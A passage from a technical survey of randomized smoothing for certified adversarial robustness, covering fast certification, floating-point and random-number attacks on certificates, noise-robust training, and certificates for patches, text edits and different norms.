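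Park and colleagues tested their own versions of two such methods, drawing on work by Seferis and others (2024) and Voráček (2024). On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 10,000 copies, the input-specific method used 5,883 on average and the early-stopping method used 7,281. The early-stopping method calculated its final radius with an ordinary Clopper–Pearson bound, so its real failure probability may be higher than stated unless Park and colleagues corrected for the repeated checks.

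#### Calculating the effect of the noise

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, avoid running the network on noisy copies. Their method runs it once on the clean image and approximates what the noise would do:

1. Treat all layers except the last as if they were linear near the image, so that φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + J·ε. Here φ(x) is the list of activations before the last layer, ε is the noise and J holds the slopes of the activations with respect to the pixels.
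2. Use this approximation, together with an estimate of the uncertainty in the last layer's weights, to obtain a Gaussian distribution for the class scores.
3. Convert that into a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1. This conversion is the Laplace bridge.
4. Draw many lists from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the leading class has the highest probability, and apply a Clopper–Pearson bound to the count.

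Drawing from a Dirichlet distribution takes much less computation than running a network. Lin and colleagues report that the method reduced the computation per image by nearly a factor of ten on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by a factor of up to 494 on small devices such as a Raspberry Pi. It also does not require a network trained on noise.

They say it preserves the formal guarantee, and they offer a theoretical justification. But the Clopper–Pearson bound in step 4 covers only the error from drawing a limited number of lists, not the difference between the approximation and the real network. If p_A is 0.95 under the approximation but 0.80 for the real network, drawing more lists only gives a more precise estimate of 0.95. The linear approximation in step 1 is accurate for small noise, but smoothing uses noise that is very large in total.

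Lin and colleagues also report higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing. Better measurement alone is unlikely to explain a large gain on the same network at the same noise level, because sampling 100,000 real copies already gives an almost exact estimate of p_A. The method is probably either certifying a somewhat different classifier or overestimating p_A, so the reliability of its certificates depends on the accuracy of its approximation.

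#### Guarantees that hold on average

Park and colleagues instead train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the vote shares from a single clean image. For the training images, they calculate the vote shares in advance from thousands of noisy copies. They then compare the surrogate's predictions with real votes on a separate calibration set and find an offset large enough to cover most of its overestimates. For a new image, the system subtracts this offset from the predicted p_A and calculates the radius from the result.

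On four image collections, the surrogate's certified accuracy at radius 0 was within 0.84 percentage points of standard smoothing's. Preparing it takes so much computation that there is a net saving only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images. Its guarantee is also much weaker than CERTIFY's. The main experiments allowed a failure probability of 0.25, so as many as a quarter of the bounds on p_A could be too high. That limit also holds only if the images in use resemble the calibration images, and adversarial examples may not. The surrogate is an ordinary neural network, so an attacker could look for a small change to an image that makes it overestimate p_A.

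*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* deals with altered images directly. It replaces the certificate, which takes a lot of computation, with a much faster proxy, such as a rule that accepts a prediction if the network's highest score exceeds a threshold. The defender sets the threshold with a calibration set of unlabelled images. The guarantee limits false approvals, in which the proxy accepts a prediction that an attack has changed. Even if an attacker alters every image by up to the permitted distance, false approvals should make up at most a fraction α of all images on average.

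The proof uses the limit on steepness from the smoothing theorem. An attack of size r can raise the average rate of an event under noise from q to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + r/σ). When r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, a false-approval rate of about 2.7% without an attack can therefore rise to at most the permitted 5% under attack. One version of the calibration works this way, with a small correction for the limited number of calibration images.

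A limit on the average is weaker than CERTIFY's guarantee. With CERTIFY, every image has at most an α chance of a false certificate, and that chance comes only from the noise draws. A proxy may falsely approve the same image every time, and its errors may be concentrated in one class, so it could meet a 5% limit over all road signs while falsely approving most stop signs. The limit is also a share of all images, so if the proxy approves only 56% of them, up to about 9% of its approvals could be false. The limit isn't guaranteed against an attacker who can choose the starting photograph, for instance by picking an unusual sign, because the calibration assumes that the original images are typical.

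The table shows the average number of network passes per image. The first three rows are for CIFAR-10 and the last two for ImageNet.

| Method | Passes | Standard sampling in the same test | What the error limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input-specific sample size | 5,883 | 10,000 | Each image |
| Early stopping | 7,281 | 10,000 | Each image, if the bound allows for repeated checks |
| Calibrated surrogate | 1 | 10,000 | The average over images like the calibration set |
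| Proxy certificate | 51 | 2,000 | The average over typical images, including altered versions |
| Proxy first, full sampling if it rejects | 829 | 2,000 | The average over typical images, including altered versions |

The proxy uses 50 of its 51 passes to choose the class by a vote and one for the certificate. Used alone, it certified 56% of the images, compared with 70% for standard smoothing, so it would abstain more often. Running the full certificate on the images that the proxy rejected raised the figure to 72%, slightly above standard smoothing, because the combined system accepts an image if either check passes.

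### When the computer breaks the proof

The smoothing theorem assumes exact arithmetic and truly Gaussian noise, but computers provide neither. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest.

#### Rounding errors

Rounding can reveal the original pixel value behind a noisy one. On a computer that keeps only three significant digits, adding noise to a pixel with the value 0 can produce 0.00473. A pixel with the value 1.00 would need noise of −0.99527 to produce the same result, but the computer stores that noise as −0.995, so the sum is 0.005. The value 0.00473 can therefore come from the pixel at 0 but not from the one at 1.00.

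*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) uses this effect to produce false certificates. Its simplest base classifier takes one number x and checks whether (x − a) + a equals x, where a = 210/255. The two are always equal in exact arithmetic, but on a real computer the check passed for all 100,000 noisy copies of a and only 46% of the noisy copies of 0. Standard smoothing at σ = 0.5 certified a radius of 1.26 around a, even with a cruder bound than Clopper–Pearson. This certificate is false because 0 is only 0.82 from a and the smoothed classifier gives it the other answer.

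The effect is stronger in images because small clues from many pixels add up. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein found another that differed by at most 2 brightness steps per colour value. At each of about 1,500 positions, a noisy value from the first image had at most a 99% chance of being a possible noisy value from the second. The chance that a whole noisy copy of the first image could also have come from the second was therefore at most 0.99^1536, or about 2 in 10 million. The theorem relies on the two images' sets of noisy copies overlapping heavily, but on the computer they had almost no copies in common.

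They then built a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Standard smoothing certified it as correct on all of the first 1,000 test images at a radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could add such a component to an ordinary network and obtain impressive certificates on a test set it had seen in advance. Voráček and Hein compare this to the diesel scandal, in which carmakers' software detected emissions tests.

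They found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary classifiers they tested, so the practical danger seems to come mainly from deliberate manipulation. They also provide a corrected procedure that restores the guarantee, assuming only a source of fair coin tosses. For images with a fixed set of brightness levels, it adds almost no computation. An auditor who certifies someone else's network therefore has little reason to use the uncorrected version.

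The same audit should check that the base classifier does not keep a record of earlier inputs. Voráček and Hein give the example of a classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and another class afterwards. CERTIFY would finish long before the change, and its certificate would then be false.

#### Tampering with the random numbers

An attacker can also corrupt the source of the noise without changing the network or the image. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, modified PCG64, the default random-number generator in NumPy, a widely used Python library. NumPy turns each 64-bit random integer into a Gaussian draw by using 8 bits to choose a section of the bell curve, 1 bit to choose the sign and the remaining 55 to choose a point within the section.

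One of their attacks changes only the sign bit. Its strongest form turns every negative draw into a positive one, so all the noisy copies are brighter than the original. The sample then misses any darker nearby images that the base classifier would label differently. Weaker forms flip only some of the signs.

Dahiya and colleagues tested the attack on 500 CIFAR-10 images, using 10,000 copies of each and σ = 0.25. They compared the radii before and after tampering for images whose predicted class stayed the same. The strongest form more than doubled the radius on 18% of these images, and in the worst case it made the radius 81 times as large. A much weaker form still more than doubled the radius on 5%. NIST's standard tests for random-number generators did not detect the tampering. Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its guidance on these tests for machine-learning uses.

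Tampering can also make a system abstain. In a cruder test, Dahiya and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with random zeros and ones. Abstentions rose from 46 to 157 out of 500, and the system had previously classified 107 of those 157 images correctly. An operator might notice the change because accuracy also fell sharply. But an operator who saw only the abstentions could easily blame close votes and sample more copies, all made with the same corrupted noise.

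## Training models that stay accurate under noise

Many abstentions occur because the base classifier is inaccurate on noisy inputs. An ordinary network is trained on clean images, which is why accuracy collapsed when Liu and colleagues added noise only at test time. When such a network is used in a smoothed classifier, its votes may be split among several classes, in which case the system abstains, or most of them may go to one wrong class.

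### Choosing a noise level

A higher σ allows larger certificates but lowers accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results showed. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) ran one pretrained CIFAR-10 system at three noise levels, with 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table gives its certified accuracy.

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
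|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

No noise level is best at every radius. An operator who knows which radius the system must certify can choose σ for that radius. Further improvement requires a base classifier with a higher p_A at the same noise level.

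### Training on noisy copies

The simplest remedy, which Cohen and colleagues used, is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keep its label. Training then minimises

L_noise = E[−log F_y(x + δ)],

where F_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct class y, and δ is the noise. Developers usually train with the same σ that the system will use in operation.

A low value of this loss limits how many noisy copies the network can misclassify. When the network misclassifies a copy, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that copy is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the average loss over an image's noisy copies is 0.069, the network misclassifies at most 10% of them, so p_A is at least 0.9.

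Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, tested this method on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 65.7% at radius 0, but certified accuracy fell to 42.8% at radius 0.5 and 22.0% at radius 1.0.

### Attacking the smoothed classifier during training

SmoothAdv, which Salman and others proposed in 2019, applies adversarial training to the smoothed classifier. Votes give an attack no gradient to follow, because a tiny change to the image usually changes none of them. SmoothAdv therefore replaces each vote with the network's probability for the correct class. For each training image x, it searches within a distance ε for the altered image x′ that maximises

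−log( (1/m) · [F_y(x′ + δ₁) + … + F_y(x′ + δ_m)] ),

and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. The search averages over noise just as an attacker does with EOT.

One set-up in Jeong and Shin's tests used 10 attack steps with 8 noisy copies each, or 80 gradient calculations before each weight update. The best version they tested at σ = 0.5 certified 37.2% of CIFAR-10 images at radius 1.0, but its accuracy at radius 0 was only 53.1%. It took 23.1 hours to train on one graphics card, compared with 4.6 hours for plain training on noisy copies.

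MACER (Zhai and others, 2020) trains models without attacking them, by directly increasing a smooth approximation of the certified radius. Training took 14.1 hours but needed about three times as much memory.

### Rewarding consistent answers

Jeong and Shin start from the fact that p_A equals 1 if the network gives the same answer on every noisy copy. They add a penalty for disagreement:

L = L_noise + λ · E[−Σ_k F̂_k(x) · log F_k(x + δ)].

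Here F̂(x) is the average of the network's class probabilities over the noisy copies, the sum runs over the classes k, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Two noisy copies per image are usually enough.

Suppose the network gives "stop" a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.5 on the other. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.73. It falls to 0.61 if both copies get 0.7, and to 0.33 if both get 0.9, so both agreement and confidence lower it. The penalty does not depend on the correct label, so two copies of a stop sign that both get 0.1 for "stop" also have a penalty of 0.33.

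The other half of the loss penalises wrong answers, and a large λ can outweigh it. On handwritten digits with λ = 40, training often produced a classifier that returned the maximum radius for every image but was no more accurate than guessing. Moderate values worked well. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5 and λ = 20, 8.7 hours of training gave a certified accuracy of 37.8% at radius 1.0, slightly above the best SmoothAdv result, and an accuracy of 59.0% at radius 0. With λ = 10, accuracy at radius 0 was 64.8%, almost the same as without the penalty, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 was still 36.4%.

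### Averaging several networks

In *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022) averaged the class scores of networks that shared a design but were trained from different random starting points. They used this average as the base classifier, so the certificate works as before.

They traced the variation in the scores to two sources, the randomness of training and the noise on the input. If ζ is the correlation between two networks' variation from one source, averaging k networks multiplies the variance from that source by

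(1 + ζ(k − 1)) / k.

The measured ζ was about 0 for training and 0.82 for the noise. By this formula, averaging 10 networks leaves 10% of the variance from training but 84% of that from the noise. An ensemble therefore mostly removes errors specific to individual networks, since noise tends to cause the same errors in all of them.

For one image, Horváth and colleagues calculated that averaging 50 networks instead of using one would increase the expected certified radius by 191%. Giving a single network 50 times as many noisy copies takes the same number of passes but would increase the radius by only 28%, because extra copies make the estimate of p_A more precise without raising p_A itself. Averaging helps only when the average is right. If most of the networks misclassify a faded stop sign, the ensemble will misclassify it more consistently than any one of them.

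Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks improved on their strongest member by 5% to 21% in average certified radius, which counts every wrong answer or abstention as zero. Very different classifiers can have the same average, such as one that certifies 10% of images at radius 4 and one that certifies 80% at radius 0.5. Sun and colleagues called average certified radius a poor metric in another 2025 paper.

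### Removing the noise first

A developer can also leave the classifier alone and clean up each noisy copy before classifying it. Salman and others introduced this approach, denoised smoothing, in 2020. The base classifier becomes

f(x + δ) = classifier(denoiser(x + δ)).

The certificate stays valid however badly the denoiser works, since a bad denoiser only lowers p_A. With a conventional denoising network, the method certified 33% of ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, according to a table of earlier results in *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (Fu and Wang, 2024).

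*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models are trained on images of the form √a · x + √(1 − a) · noise, with a ranging from almost 1 to almost 0. Dividing by √a gives the original image plus noise with a standard deviation of √((1 − a)/a). To match a noise level σ, measured on the model's own brightness scale, the developer sets a = 1/(1 + σ²), multiplies the noisy image by √a and runs a single denoising step. For σ = 0.5, a is 0.8. One diffusion model can therefore handle every noise level, whereas the earlier method needed a separate denoiser for each.

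In Fu and Wang's table, the diffusion version reaches 71.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, more than twice the earlier figure, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The developer doesn't have to train anything, but running the method takes a lot of computation because every noisy copy has to pass through both the denoiser and the classifier. In the ImageNet system that Sun and colleagues ran, these had 552 million and 305 million parameters. Even for small CIFAR-10 images, certification with 10,000 copies took 14 seconds per image on a fast graphics card.

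### Adjusting a small part of a large model

Fu and Wang avoid the extra network by teaching a large pretrained classifier to read noisy images itself. They minimise the same loss as in training on noisy copies, but change very few parameters. Their most successful technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes a layer's weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

h = W₀x + BAx.

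A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. If B has two columns and A has two rows, together they have 3,072. LoRA trained 81,000 parameters in total, in a model of 86.6 million. When the defender has access only to a model's outputs, Fu and Wang instead learn a pattern to add to the image's pixels, and estimate the gradient by trying small changes.

Fu and Wang's CIFAR-10 results for LoRA, from 94.6% to 98.2%, look far better than anyone else's, but the comparison is probably unsound. They label the columns of their table with noise levels, yet the entries for earlier methods match certified accuracy at radii of those sizes, while their own entries seem to be accuracy at radius 0 under that much noise. On ImageNet they put LoRA about 10 percentage points behind the diffusion denoiser, and the same problem could mean that the real difference is larger.

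The tuned ImageNet network had a listed accuracy of only 3.9% on clean images. It had apparently become as poor at classifying clean photographs as an ordinary network is at classifying noisy ones. An operator therefore could not save time by switching off the noise when an attack seemed unlikely.

### A noise level for each input

The best noise level differs between images, but trying several for each image and keeping the one that gives the largest radius would invalidate the certificate. Suppose a system picks σ = 1.0 for a photograph and certifies "stop" with a radius of 0.8. An attacker then alters the photograph by 0.3, and the system picks σ = 0.25 for the altered version. The certificate guarantees that the classifier smoothed with σ = 1.0 would still predict "stop", but the system is now using the one smoothed with σ = 0.25, which may predict "speed limit".

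The problem remains even when σ varies only slightly. In d dimensions, Gaussian noise has a typical length of σ√d, with a spread of about 0.7σ. For CIFAR-10, the typical length is 13.9 at σ = 0.25 and 14.4 at σ = 0.26, with a spread of about 0.18. The length alone is therefore usually enough to identify the noise level, and a worst-case base classifier could change its output accordingly. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* showed that the worst-case proof therefore allows σ to vary very little.

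Dual smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, allows large differences between images but proves that σ stays constant around each one:

1. An estimator network chooses a noise level from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The system smooths the estimator as well, using a fixed noise level at least as large as any on the list. This gives a radius R_σ within which the choice cannot change.
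2. The system smooths the classifier with the chosen noise level and obtains a class and an ordinary certified radius R_c.
3. It returns the class with the smaller of the two radii.

Every image within R_σ gets the same noise level and therefore the same smoothed classifier, so the usual theorem applies there. With R_σ = 0.6 and R_c = 0.9, the certified radius is the smaller of the two, 0.6. Each vote gets half of the failure probability α, so the chance that either fails is still at most α. Halving α hardly affects the radius, which falls from 0.828 to 0.827 with 100,000 copies, σ = 1.0 and 80% of the votes. Some earlier methods kept σ constant by storing a region around each input they had processed, so an answer could depend on which inputs came before it.

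To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every noise level, using 100 copies, and turn the radii R_i into target probabilities:

y_i = exp(R_i) / Σ_j exp(R_j).

An image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0 has targets of 14%, 71% and 14%, while one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 has targets of 32%, 36% and 32%. The estimator therefore learns to avoid the mistakes that would reduce the radius most. For ImageNet, the certification took 128 graphics cards 42 hours. In use, the extra vote makes certification about 60% slower, and it may itself be too close to call.

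### Certified accuracy from 2019 to 2025

The tables use σ = 0.5 for every method except dual smoothing, which chooses among several noise levels. Clean accuracy is certified accuracy at radius 0. The results up to 2020 come from Jeong and Shin, who used 100,000 noisy copies per image, and the later ones from Sun and colleagues, who used 10,000.

| Year | Method (CIFAR-10) | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Radius 1.25 |
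|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Noisy copies | 65.7% | 42.8% | 32.5% | 14.1% |
| 2019 | SmoothAdv, standard settings | 64.4% | 49.0% | 40.6% | 27.4% |
| 2020 | MACER | 64.2% | 49.9% | 42.3% | 27.6% |
| 2020 | Consistency penalty, λ = 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 43.8% | 29.4% |
| 2022 | Diffusion denoiser | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% |
| 2025 | Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% |

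| Year | Method (ImageNet) | Clean | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Noisy copies | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% |
| 2019 | SmoothAdv | 54% | 49% | 43% | 37% | 0% |
| 2020 | Consistency penalty, λ = 10 | 54% | 48% | 41% | 37% | 0% |
| 2022 | Diffusion denoiser | 74% | 64% | 52% | 35% | 0% |
| 2025 | Dual smoothing, fine-tuned | 74% | 61% | 48% | 34% | 17% |

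Large pretrained models brought most of the improvement on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they raised clean accuracy, but a much smaller network trained with the 2020 consistency penalty still certified more images at every radius in the table. The newer methods' smaller samples put them at a disadvantage near the maximum radius. Certifying a radius of 1.5 at σ = 0.5 allows at most 3 of 10,000 noisy copies to be classified differently from the majority, or about 100 of 100,000.

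A well-chosen fixed noise level matches or beats dual smoothing on ImageNet at all of these radii. The denoiser with σ = 0.5 does as well or better up to radius 1.5, and with σ = 1.0 it certifies 24% of the photographs at radius 2.0, compared with 17% for dual smoothing. But its clean accuracy at σ = 1.0 is only 56%. Dual smoothing suits an operator who wants high clean accuracy and some large certificates from the same system.

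Choosing the best model for each radius gives higher figures. The earlier results that Fu and Wang collected include 63.4% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. In 2026, Dhar and colleagues reported 56.7% for HyCAS with σ = 0.25, which is lower than the 63.4% and slightly lower than the 57.6% that Jeong and Shin achieved at the same noise level in 2020.

### Mismatched noise in a traffic classifier

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* shows most clearly how far abstention depends on training. Its systems turn the measurements of each network connection into text, which a fine-tuned language model, either LLaMA3-8B or Qwen3-8B, classifies as normal traffic or one of several types of attack. An attacker can directly set some measurements, such as port numbers and packet sizes, but not those that depend on the remote server. The method adds noise only to the measurements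 an attacker can set, and certifies predictions only against changes to those.

The study used one clean and two noisy copies of each example for training, with σ = 0.25. Each certificate used 200 noisy copies and α = 0.001.

| Dataset | Measurements | Set by the attacker | Classes | Connections tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 25 | 14 | 4 | 160 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 82 | 25 | 3 | 120 |
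| RT-IoT2022 | 83 | 27 | 5 | 168 |

Noisy training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.05 on the first two datasets from 14–57% to 68–100%. Before noisy training, LLaMA3-8B scored 33.3% on HIKARI-2021, the score it would get by giving every connection the same answer. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, reached 53–74% across the three datasets without noisy training, so some types of model tolerate noise much better than others.

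Abstention fell most for LLaMA3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018. The system abstained on 68% of the 160 connections (about 109) with noise on all 25 measurements, but on 8% (12) with noise on only the 14 that an attacker can set. Certified accuracy rose from 4% to 76%. But the model had trained with noise on those 14 alone, so the test on all 25 included a kind of noise that was absent from its training. The study therefore trained another copy with noise on all 25.

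| Noise in training | Noise in testing | Abstention rate | Certified accuracy at radius 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 measurements | All 25 | 68% | 4% |
| All 25 | All 25 | about 27% | 57% |
| 14 measurements | 14 measurements | 8% | 76% |

Certified accuracy rose by 72 percentage points, of which 53 came from matching the training noise to the test noise and 19 from restricting the noise to the attacker's measurements. Abstention fell by 60 points, of which about 41 came from matching the noise and the rest from restricting it.

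This result is for one model on one dataset. For Qwen3-8B on the same data, abstention fell from 44% to 14%. On HIKARI-2021, the two models' abstention rates started at only 15% and 1%, and LLaMA3-8B did better with noise on everything in both training and testing, with a certified accuracy of 99% compared with 82%. On RT-IoT2022, the restricted method abstained on 78% of connections with LLaMA3-8B and 60% with Qwen3-8B. Training with four noisy copies per example instead of two cut these rates to 12% and 3%, but it doubled LLaMA3-8B's abstention rate on CIC-IDS-2018, from 8% to 16%.

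Once the models had trained with noise on all measurements, adding test noise to the measurements an attacker can change gave no advantage on average over adding it to random sets of the same size. Certified accuracy was 70% with noise on the attacker's measurements and 72% with noise on the random sets. The argument for using the attacker's measurements is that the certificate then covers changes an attacker can make.

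The test sets had at most 40 connections per class, and the study trained each model only once. Its abstention rates also varied between runs. For Qwen3-8B on CIC-IDS-2018, the rate was 14% in one run and 23% in another with the same number of noisy copies. Increasing the copies from 200 to 1,000 reduced the higher rate to 17.5%, but certified accuracy rose only from 67.5% to 68.1%, so most of the extra answers were wrong or had a radius below 0.05.

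## What the certificates cover and what they leave out

The Gaussian theorem covers only changes that are small in the ℓ2 norm. Sticking a patch on a stop sign, brightening a whole photograph or rewriting a sentence can easily fall outside that set. Defenders can cover some other kinds of change by replacing the Gaussian noise with different randomness, but each replacement again covers only one kind. For small changes to every pixel of a large image, no known choice of noise works well.

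### Noise for the ℓ1 norm

The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of all the individual changes:

‖δ‖₁ = |δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_d|.

In the earlier four-pixel image, brightening every pixel by 3 gives an ℓ1 norm of 12, while brightening one pixel by 6 gives an ℓ1 norm of 6. The ℓ1 norm therefore suits attacks that change a few values by a lot. The ℓ1 norm is never smaller than the ℓ2 norm, so a Gaussian certificate with radius 0.32 also covers every change with an ℓ1 norm below 0.32.

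Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than Gaussian noise, was the first alternative. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, describe how Lecuyer and colleagues used it to certify ℓ1 changes through differential privacy. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, later found the exact radius for a whole family of distributions, including Laplace, Gaussian and uniform noise. If each colour value gets independent noise with cumulative distribution F, then

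R₁ = F⁻¹(p_A).

The formula contains only the noise on a single value because the worst-case attack puts the entire ℓ1 budget into one value. The table compares the three distributions at the same standard deviation, 0.25.

| p_A | Laplace | Gaussian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close. It can never certify a radius above half its width, a limit of 0.43 here, but a defender who needs a larger radius can use wider noise. When Yang and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius, uniform noise certified 49% of ImageNet photographs at an ℓ1 radius of 1, compared with 40% for Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 59% and 39%. At radius 4 on ImageNet, uniform noise certified 25% and Laplace noise 14%. An ℓ1 radius of 4 allows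 an attacker to change four colour values across the full brightness range, or 1,020 values by one step each.

Yang and colleagues also worked out which shape of noise gives the largest radius when p_A is barely above one half. The surfaces of equal density should form a shape known in physics as a Wulff crystal. For the ℓ1 norm it is a cube, which uniform noise fills evenly. For the ℓ2 norm it is a sphere, the shape Gaussian noise already has, and none of the other spherical distributions they tried did better.

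### Hiding most of the image

A patch attack replaces all the pixels in one small area with any values the attacker chooses. On a CIFAR-10 image, a patch of 5 by 5 pixels contains 75 colour values and can change the image by an ℓ2 distance of up to 8.7, far more than the radius of any Gaussian certificate for such images. But the attacker controls only that area, so the patch doesn't affect a classifier whose input excludes it.

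Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, train a base classifier to recognise images from a narrow vertical strip, with everything else hidden. It votes once for each possible position of the strip. A patch m pixels wide overlaps m + s − 1 strips of width s, so the attacker can change at most that many votes. Each changed vote can take one from the leader and give one to the runner-up. The result is therefore safe if the leader is ahead by more than

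2(m + s − 1) votes.

Suppose the strips are 4 pixels wide and the image is 32 pixels wide. A 5-pixel patch overlaps 8 of the 32 strips, so an attacker can change at most 8 votes. If "stop" leads "speed limit" by 25 votes to 7, the attacker can only reduce the lead to 17 to 15, and the prediction is certified. A vote of 23 to 9 could become 15 to 17, so it gets no certificate. A vote of 24 to 8 could become a tie, so it is certified only if the tie-breaking rule favours "stop".

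The system can count all 32 votes instead of sampling them, so its certificate has no failure probability. An earlier method for scattered pixel changes showed the classifier a random selection of pixels, for example 45 of the 784 in an image of a handwritten digit. There are about 4 × 10⁷³ such selections, so a defender could only sample them. Scattered pixels are also more likely than a block of pixels to include part of a patch. In an 8 by 8 image with a 3 by 3 patch, the probability is 46% for four separately chosen pixels and 25% for a block of four.

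On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of images against 5 by 5 patches, with 83.8% clean accuracy. The best earlier certified defence had certified 30.3%, with 47.8% clean accuracy. Against 42 by 42 patches on ImageNet, they certified only 13.9%, with 44.6% clean accuracy. The guarantee covers one square patch up to a size fixed in advance. It does not cover a faint change to the whole image, or several stickers spread over a road sign unless one such square encloses them all.

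### Deleting words

Text has no brightness values for a defender to add noise to, and an attacker can change its length. Changes to a text are usually measured by edit distance, the smallest number of token deletions, insertions and substitutions that turn one text into another. Tokens are the words or word fragments that a language model reads.

In *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), the defender makes each copy of a text by deleting each token independently with probability ψ, and a classifier votes on what remains. Although the defender only deletes tokens, the certificate also covers insertions and substitutions. If an attacker replaces r tokens, the defender deletes all r replacements with probability ψ^r, and what remains could equally have come from the original text. Replacing r tokens can therefore lower the top-class probability by at most 1 − ψ^r.

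With ψ = 0.9 and p_A = 0.95, the leading class keeps a probability of at least 0.54 after five substitutions, but six could bring it down to 0.48. Substitutions are the worst case, so the certificate covers any combination of five edits. At this setting, however, the classifier receives only about 20 words of a 200-word review. At ψ = 0.5, even a unanimous vote gives no certificate against a single substitution.

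Long texts can lose a larger share of their words and still be recognisable, so AdaptDel raises the deletion rate with length. An attacker can then change the deletion rate by inserting words, the same problem that arises when the noise level varies between images. Huang and colleagues solve it by bounding the worst case for each possible pair of lengths. In tests on four language tasks, they report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate rose by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a 200-token text and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about five more edits, because each extra edit multiplies the number of covered texts by roughly a million.

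A text certificate can also guarantee a wrong label. Inserting "not" into "the film was good" is one edit, and it reverses the correct answer. A sentiment classifier certified against one edit to the original sentence must give the altered sentence the same label. Edit distance measures how much of the text has changed, so a defender who relies on it is assuming that small changes preserve the meaning.

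### Why large images are harder to protect

Many tests of image defences allow the attacker to change every colour value by up to 8 of 255 brightness steps, which is an ℓ∞ limit. A change of at most ε to each of d values has an ℓ2 norm of at most ε√d. A defender can therefore convert a Gaussian certificate by dividing:

R∞ = R₂ / √d.

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. Dividing an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 by √d gives an ℓ∞ radius of 0.0013, or a third of one brightness step. Stored images change in whole steps, so this ℓ∞ radius covers no altered image. Even an ℓ2 radius of 3, which Cohen and colleagues certified for 12% of ImageNet photographs, covers slightly less than two steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, where √d is about 55, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 covers 2.3 steps.

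Cohen and colleagues suspected that other noise distributions might work for other norms. For the ℓ∞ norm, three papers from 2020 suggest that little improvement is possible.

#### Independent noise

Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider noise that is drawn separately for each value from one symmetric, continuous distribution with standard deviation σ. They assume that the defender knows only p_A, which must be at least one half, and p_B. Their proof uses an unfavourable base classifier:

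1. The classifier adds up all d values and compares the total with a cut-off.
2. Independent noise partly cancels in a sum, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only σ√d.
3. An attacker who raises every value by ε raises the total by εd.
4. The attacker therefore overcomes the noise once ε is a small multiple of σ/√d.

This gives

R∞ ≤ σ / (2√2 · √d) · (1/√(1 − p_A) + 1/√p_B).

For p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the limit on the ℓ∞ radius is 2.24σ/√d. Gaussian noise achieves 1.28σ/√d, so no other independent noise with the same σ can improve on it by more than a factor of 1.75. Uniform noise, the best choice for ℓ1, does much worse for ℓ∞ because its largest possible radius shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For ℓ2 changes, the general limit does not shrink as the image grows.

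#### Any noise

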